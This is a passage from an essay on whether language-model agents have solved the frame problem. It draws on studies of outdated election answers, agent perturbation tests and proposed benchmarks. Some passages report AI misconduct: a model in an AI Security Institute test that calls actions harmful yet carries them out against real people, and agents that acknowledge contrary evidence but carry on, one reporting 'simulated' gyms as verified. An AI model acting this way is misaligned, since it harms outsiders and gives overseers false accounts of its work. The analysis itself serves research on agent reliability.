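A program answering questions about an election can't safely assume that earlier information is still correct. A library's rule for returning books is probably the same as last year's, but election dates and candidates change, and a state may have changed its deadlines or identification requirements.

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong before the US midterm elections in November. The figures below come from a study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder describes it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Researchers put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote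 contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported a higher figure, with nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. That count included answers that merely left something out, so the later, lower figure doesn't show that the chatbots improved in between.

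Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the study through its developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good said it had compared the two means of access and found similar results.

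Some of these errors may be misapplications of the law of inertia, in which a chatbot assumes that an old deadline still holds for a new election. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones. The published accounts don't trace the error to its source. Claude may have held an outdated belief, drawn from its training data or an old web page, or it may have misread a current page.

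Gardner reports that the choice of service mattered more than the choice of question, which suggests that much of the problem is fixable. If current models couldn't tell when a rule might have changed, we would expect all the services to do badly on the same questions. A service can reduce such errors by always checking an official source before answering a question about voting. The designer would again be deciding what is relevant, but for voting deadlines that is probably what we want.

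### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

An agent can also do the wrong thing even when it has all the relevant facts. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, examines a security test in which a model took harmful actions against people outside the test. The model often called such actions harmful when researchers asked about them separately, but it often carried them out when the researchers replayed the scenario.

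This looks like what happened with GLM-5.1, which described the flaw in an impossible plan and then went ahead with it, but the cause may be different. R1's goal was to save its battery, and it would presumably have left the wagon alone if it had thought of the bomb. A model that does something it can recognise as harmful may be pursuing an aim that influences its behaviour more than the harm does. If so, it hasn't failed to use its knowledge, and a better memory or sense of relevance wouldn't help.

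One way to distinguish these explanations is to give the agent the fact and see whether it acts differently. The Institute told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. So missing information alone can't explain the harm. The result fits the explanation based on aims but doesn't prove it, because a model can also take in a fact and give it too little weight, as many did with the car wash.

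A single remark about the law was enough to make Cash cancel the onion contract, which is what we would expect if the agents had overlooked the law. But these agents were easy to persuade of almost anything. Claudius also believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg".

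## Whether open-world success is the right test

The agents in Anthropic's shop ran a business in three cities and nearly made an illegal contract for onions. Whether the business is evidence that the frame problem is solved, or the near-miss with the onion contract is evidence that it isn't, depends on which version of the problem we mean.

### The narrow problem

The narrow problem was to describe in logic what actions change without listing what they leave alone. A program with the successor state axioms for the shooting story does this. It can prove that Fred dies, although nobody wrote down that waiting leaves a gun loaded. But the program can't handle anything outside that story. If the gun jams, it still proves that Fred is dead, and it couldn't do an open-ended task such as running a shop.

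A language-model agent, by contrast, can order stock, chase a late delivery and answer a complaint, but nobody could inspect it and find a short list of formulas for what each of those actions changes. So solving the narrow problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well in the open world.

If an agent that acts only on what it can prove, like the program McCarthy and Hayes imagined, could run a shop, it must have some way of carrying facts forward. Otherwise its proofs would stop where the telephone proof did. Someone would still have to inspect the program to check that it wasn't using 50,000 frame axioms.

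The answer also depends on how much we expect of a solution. Lormand objects that Reiter's method avoids huge numbers of axioms only by using "hugely and implausibly bold" ones, such as the assumption that we know all the possible causes of a certain effect. McCarthy also wanted a system that people could tell about new things. By that standard, an inability to cope outside a closed domain counts against the program.

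A more direct test is to tell the program something new and count the old formulas that someone has to change. The designer only has to add one effect to describe another way of emptying the gun, but has to add a condition to each effect of shooting if the program is told that guns can jam. This test measures what McCarthy cared about without requiring the program to succeed at an open-world task such as running a shop.

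### The wide problem

The case for using open-world success as the test is much better here. As Dreyfus argued, success in a small artificial world proves little, because the designer has already picked out what matters. A fair test therefore needs a setting where nobody has made that selection in advance.

Miracchi goes further and includes competent behaviour in her definition of the problem. An agent that ran a shop as well as a good shopkeeper would therefore seem to be at least part of an answer.

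Neither of them would have stopped there, though. Brooks's robots got around real rooms, and Dreyfus still thought they had sidestepped the problem. Miracchi wants an explanation with three parts: a description of the intelligent behaviour, a description of the machinery and surroundings that produce it, and an account of how changing the second changes the first. A successful agent gives us some behaviour to describe, and the other two parts remain to be done. (She doesn't insist on one general theory, and thinks we may only be able to explain how an agent uses information in a certain range of situations.)

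Fodor rejects the test for a simpler reason. People already succeed in the open world, and he wanted to know how they find the relevant facts. A machine that also finds them, by means nobody understands, is a second case to explain. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind, in which some people attribute the models' performance to human-like abilities and others to shallow pattern matching. Both sides accept that the models perform well, so citing that performance again won't settle the dispute.

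Success would still matter to Fodor's argument, because he also claimed that classical computation couldn't find what was relevant in time to act on it. An agent running on ordinary computers that reliably did this would show that some computation can. Fodor could reply that a neural network isn't a classical computer in his sense, because it doesn't manipulate sentence-like symbols. That may be right, but it would limit his conclusion to one style of programming. An artificial agent is also much easier to study than a brain. He and Wu, for example, could swap a single message inside their small model and see which answer came out.

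An agent can fail in the open world for reasons unrelated to relevance. It may be too eager to please, as Claudius was, or it may see the harm but give more weight to another aim. A failure is evidence about the wide problem only if the agent overlooked a fact that it had or could easily have found, and that would have changed what it did. The onion contract probably meets these conditions, but the discounts on tungsten cubes probably don't.

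### Poisoned turkey and glued glasses

In his example of making a midnight snack, Dennett suggested two ways to judge an agent that are more informative than a record of its successes.

One test is to consider what the agent would have done if things had been different. For someone making a turkey sandwich, this means asking whether they would have done the same thing if told that the turkey was poisoned, the beer explosive or the plate dirty. Dennett contrasts a sensible person with the Sphex wasp, which mindlessly repeats its routine for checking its burrow. One good sandwich doesn't show whether its maker would have heeded a warning, because someone who would have ignored it would make the same sandwich when nothing was wrong.

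This is the reasoning behind Li and colleagues' paired questions about lamps and couches. It's also a reason to be careful with success stories about agents, which usually describe only one of the two cases. Dennett's version is a little too easy, however, because someone *tells* you about the poison, while in the open world the fact may be in an old message that nobody mentions.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons with agents in *AgentPerturb*, using 25 professional tasks, in fields such as banking and law, and 25 tasks that involve several pieces of software. They changed one input at a time, either the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier or the descriptions of the tools. Each change removed something, added something irrelevant or put in something false, but left a way to succeed. All ten models did worse on both sets of tasks.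 On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0, the highest score before the changes, to 47.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6.

So an agent can score high under normal conditions and still be very fragile. But most of these changes test whether the agent can reach the same goal despite a bad input. Dennett's poisoned turkey example tests whether the agent changes course when it should, and a full test needs to cover both abilities.

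Dennett's second criterion is surprise, as when a snack-making robot finds the beer glass glued to the shelf. The surprise must change what the agent does next, so a language model doesn't meet the criterion merely by giving an unexpected sentence a low probability. A robot would fail if it registered the glue and then poured the beer where the glass should have been.

Agents often don't use a solution they have come across. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent would come across it. In one set of tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh". Agents came across the file in about 80% of attempts, but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In another set, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts,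 but the model used the command in only 0.5%.

The agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating, just as a person might not use exam answers they had found. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because telling agents to explore before acting also improved their scores on the original tasks, which had no planted solution. The models were also weaker than the best current ones.

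*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in long tasks that failed. In 68 (72%) of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before its effects showed. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent assigned to check some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next step but kept the mistaken belief.

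Evidence from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple grid games without instructions, is more encouraging. Players have to work out both the rules and the goal. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played and compared what they said with the written reasoning of language-model agents. In successful runs, the agents later corrected 76% of their wrong conclusions about the rules (451 of 593), and the people corrected 73% (11 of 15).

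These two results conflict less than they seem to. One comes only from failed runs and the other only from successful ones, so neither shows how often agents respond to surprises in general. The games also make responding easy, since every move gets an immediate response, whereas in an office a wrong belief can last for weeks before anything contradicts it. Several of the agents also had help from software designed to store experience or test hypotheses.

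### Cognitive wheels

Even if an agent passed both of Dennett's tests, he would still have asked how it did so. He called a design for some part of thinking a "cognitive wheel" if it is "profoundly unbiological, however wizardly and elegant" it may be as technology. The name refers to the fact that wheels are a wonderful invention, but animals don't have them, apart from some microscopic creatures with rotating tails.

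Dennett suspected that every proposal at the time for dealing with the frame problem was a cognitive wheel. He imagined a future robot that used a debugged version of McCarthy's circumscription and got around well outside toy environments, which is close to open-world success. He doubted that the details of how it worked would tell us much about how the brain works.

A cognitive wheel can fully answer the question of how to build a machine that finds what is relevant, but it doesn't answer Fodor's question about how people do it. Similarly, a wheel is an excellent way to get across the country, but it won't help you understand how a horse gallops. Someone who rejects a working agent merely because it's unlike a brain has switched from the engineering question to Fodor's.

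Dennett pointed out that a model built entirely from unbiological parts can still resemble the mind at a higher level of description. A language model's attention looks like a cognitive wheel, but Liu and colleagues found some similarities in how people and agents approached the games. Both tested hypotheses, and both compared the games with ones they knew (in 26% of the human runs and 22% of the successful agent runs). One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in Mario, tried it, and dropped the idea. But people were much more likely than agents to describe a rule only roughly (50% against 14%).

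I would not put much weight on this sort of resemblance.

 Language models learned to write from human text, so their notes would probably sound human whatever produced them.

### One ability or several

The term "frame problem" has come to cover at least six abilities, and each needs its own measure. Whether AI has solved it therefore need not have a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* notes that there are no shared criteria for a solution, but it gives each model a single total out of 60. That total can't show whether a model lost marks for forgetting what had changed or for missing what mattered.

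| Ability | What the agent has to do | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Treat unaffected facts as unchanged | Share of unaffected facts it wrongly changes |
| Side effects | Update facts that an action changes indirectly | Share of unmentioned indirect changes it gets right |
| Preconditions | Notice what would stop a plan from working | How much more often it objects when the plan is blocked than when it isn't |
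| Relevance | Use a fact that bears on a decision without a reminder | How much more often its choice changes with a relevant fact than with an irrelevant one |
| Revising beliefs | Give up a belief that new evidence undermines, and keep the rest | Two rates: outdated beliefs kept, and sound beliefs dropped |
| Noticing novelty | Respond to something it had no reason to expect | Share of unexpected observations it follows up, and its rate of false alarms |

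Most rows need two numbers or a comparison, because an agent can do well on one side by doing badly on the other. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, shows this for revising beliefs. The test gives a model some premises and a question, changes one premise, and asks the question again. Where the answer should have changed, Qwen3-4B kept a previously correct answer 60% of the time. Where it should have stayed the same, the model never changed a correct one. A test with only the second kind of case would have made it look perfect. (It's a very small model, and there were only 20 cases.)

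The best argument for a single underlying ability is that stronger models tend to do better at all of this. Wu and colleagues found that models' resistance to the impossible plans in their test correlated closely with general reasoning ability. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. There is also a theoretical argument that one good model of the world would cover persistence, side effects and preconditions. An agent that could predict the consequences of its actions well enough would know that the teapot stays put, the spoon moves with the cup, and an object nailed to the floor won't lift.

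That argument is fairly convincing for those three, but it doesn't extend to relevance. Dennett's R1D1 could predict perfectly and still not think of the bomb in time. The evidence for a single ability is also weaker than it first looks. Xu and colleagues found a link between capability and robustness, but with only ten models it was not statistically significant, and the models' rankings on the two sets of tasks were almost unrelated. Two DeepSeek models one point apart in general capability lost 4% and 47% of their scores on the professional tasks.

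Even tests of much the same thing can disagree. Four models appear both in the paired questions by Li and colleagues and in the impossible plans by Wu and colleagues:

| | Selectivity on paired questions | Impossible plans avoided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.88 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.84 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 41.2% |

The model that did best of the four on one test did worst on the other. Both tests involve unstated conditions, but the paired questions offer a choice between two actions, while the impossible plans require the model to refuse a request. A model can notice a problem and still go along with it. GLM-5.1 noticed the flaw in about 71% of the impossible plans and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 68%, yet Claude avoided the trap twice as often.

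So these abilities are related, but a test of one can't replace a test of another. Improving an agent may also strengthen some of them while weakening others. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a special tool for editing files, the agents completed more programming tasks but were less likely to look at a solution they had come across.

### How many mistakes are too many

Each ability also comes in degrees, and small differences matter in long tasks. Suppose an agent overlooks something important in 1% of its steps, independently each time. It has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an oversight. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten oversights, the chance that none remains is about 90%. Noticing surprises can therefore help as much as a tenfold improvement in foresight, which fits Dennett's view that people get by on sloppy planning and frequent checks.

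No sensible standard can require an agent never to miss anything, because people miss things too. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a survey in which 71.5% of 10,000 people answered the car wash question correctly, by saying to drive. That was better than 48 of the 53 models, but more than a quarter of the people still failed a question that critics have used to show that AI lacks common sense.

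The human baseline depends heavily on which people we ask, and how. The raters in the study by Li and colleagues did much better on its questions, though the choice of questions slightly favored them. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same information and the same chance to check their work, and it should also account for the consequences of mistakes. Someone who walks to the car wash realizes on arrival that they needed the car, but an agent that misreads a contract may repeat the error for thousands of customers before anyone notices.

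### Changing one fact at a time

An experiment could combine an open-ended task with Dennett's question about what the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose an office assistant agent has access to months of email, a calendar and the web, and someone asks it to order lunch for 12 people on Friday. The experimenter runs the task many times, changing one detail between runs without telling the agent.

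| Ability | Detail that matters | Matching detail that doesn't | Right response to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A guest once mentioned a peanut allergy | A guest once mentioned a cat allergy | Order food without peanuts |
| Side effects | The meeting moves to another building | The meeting gets a new title | Change the delivery address |
| Preconditions | The usual caterer closes on Fridays | The usual caterer closes on Mondays | Find another caterer |
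| Revising beliefs | A later email cuts the lunch budget | A later email cuts the travel budget | Spend less |
| Noticing novelty | The caterer confirms 120 lunches | The caterer confirms 12 lunches | Query the order |

The third column also tests persistence, because the agent should leave the lunch order unchanged after a new title or a cut in the travel budget.

Each row's score is the selectivity measure from the paired questions. If an agent avoids peanuts in 45 of 50 runs with the peanut allergy and in 5 of 50 with the cat allergy, its score is 0.8, with a margin of error of about 0.12. An agent that never orders peanuts scores 0.

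When an agent fails a task, for example by ordering peanuts for a guest who is allergic to them, the experimenter can run the task again with the missing fact stated in the request. If the agent now leaves out the peanuts, it probably failed the first time because it didn't find the allergy or didn't connect it with lunch. If it still orders them, the failure has another cause, perhaps that the agent gives too little weight to the guest's safety.

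The experimenter should grade the order the agent placed, not the explanation it gave. If another language model does the grading, the experimenter shouldn't tell it which condition the pair is about. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model that information, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers in cases where the condition didn't apply.

A single lunch order would show only how an agent handles that order. The experiment would need many different tasks, partly because the models Xu and colleagues tested ranked so differently in two environments. With enough tasks, it could also help show whether there is a single ability. If there is, agents that do well on one row should do well on the others, and training on one row should improve performance on the rest.

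A designed test can include only the facts that someone thought of, such as the peanuts. Researchers could get around this by taking the facts from real incidents. After an agent in ordinary use makes a mistake or avoids one, they could rebuild the situation and run it with and without the fact that mattered. Nobody designing a test of a vending business would have thought of the Onion Futures Act, but once an engineer had asked about onions, it would have been easy to rerun the conversation with potatoes, which the Act doesn't cover.
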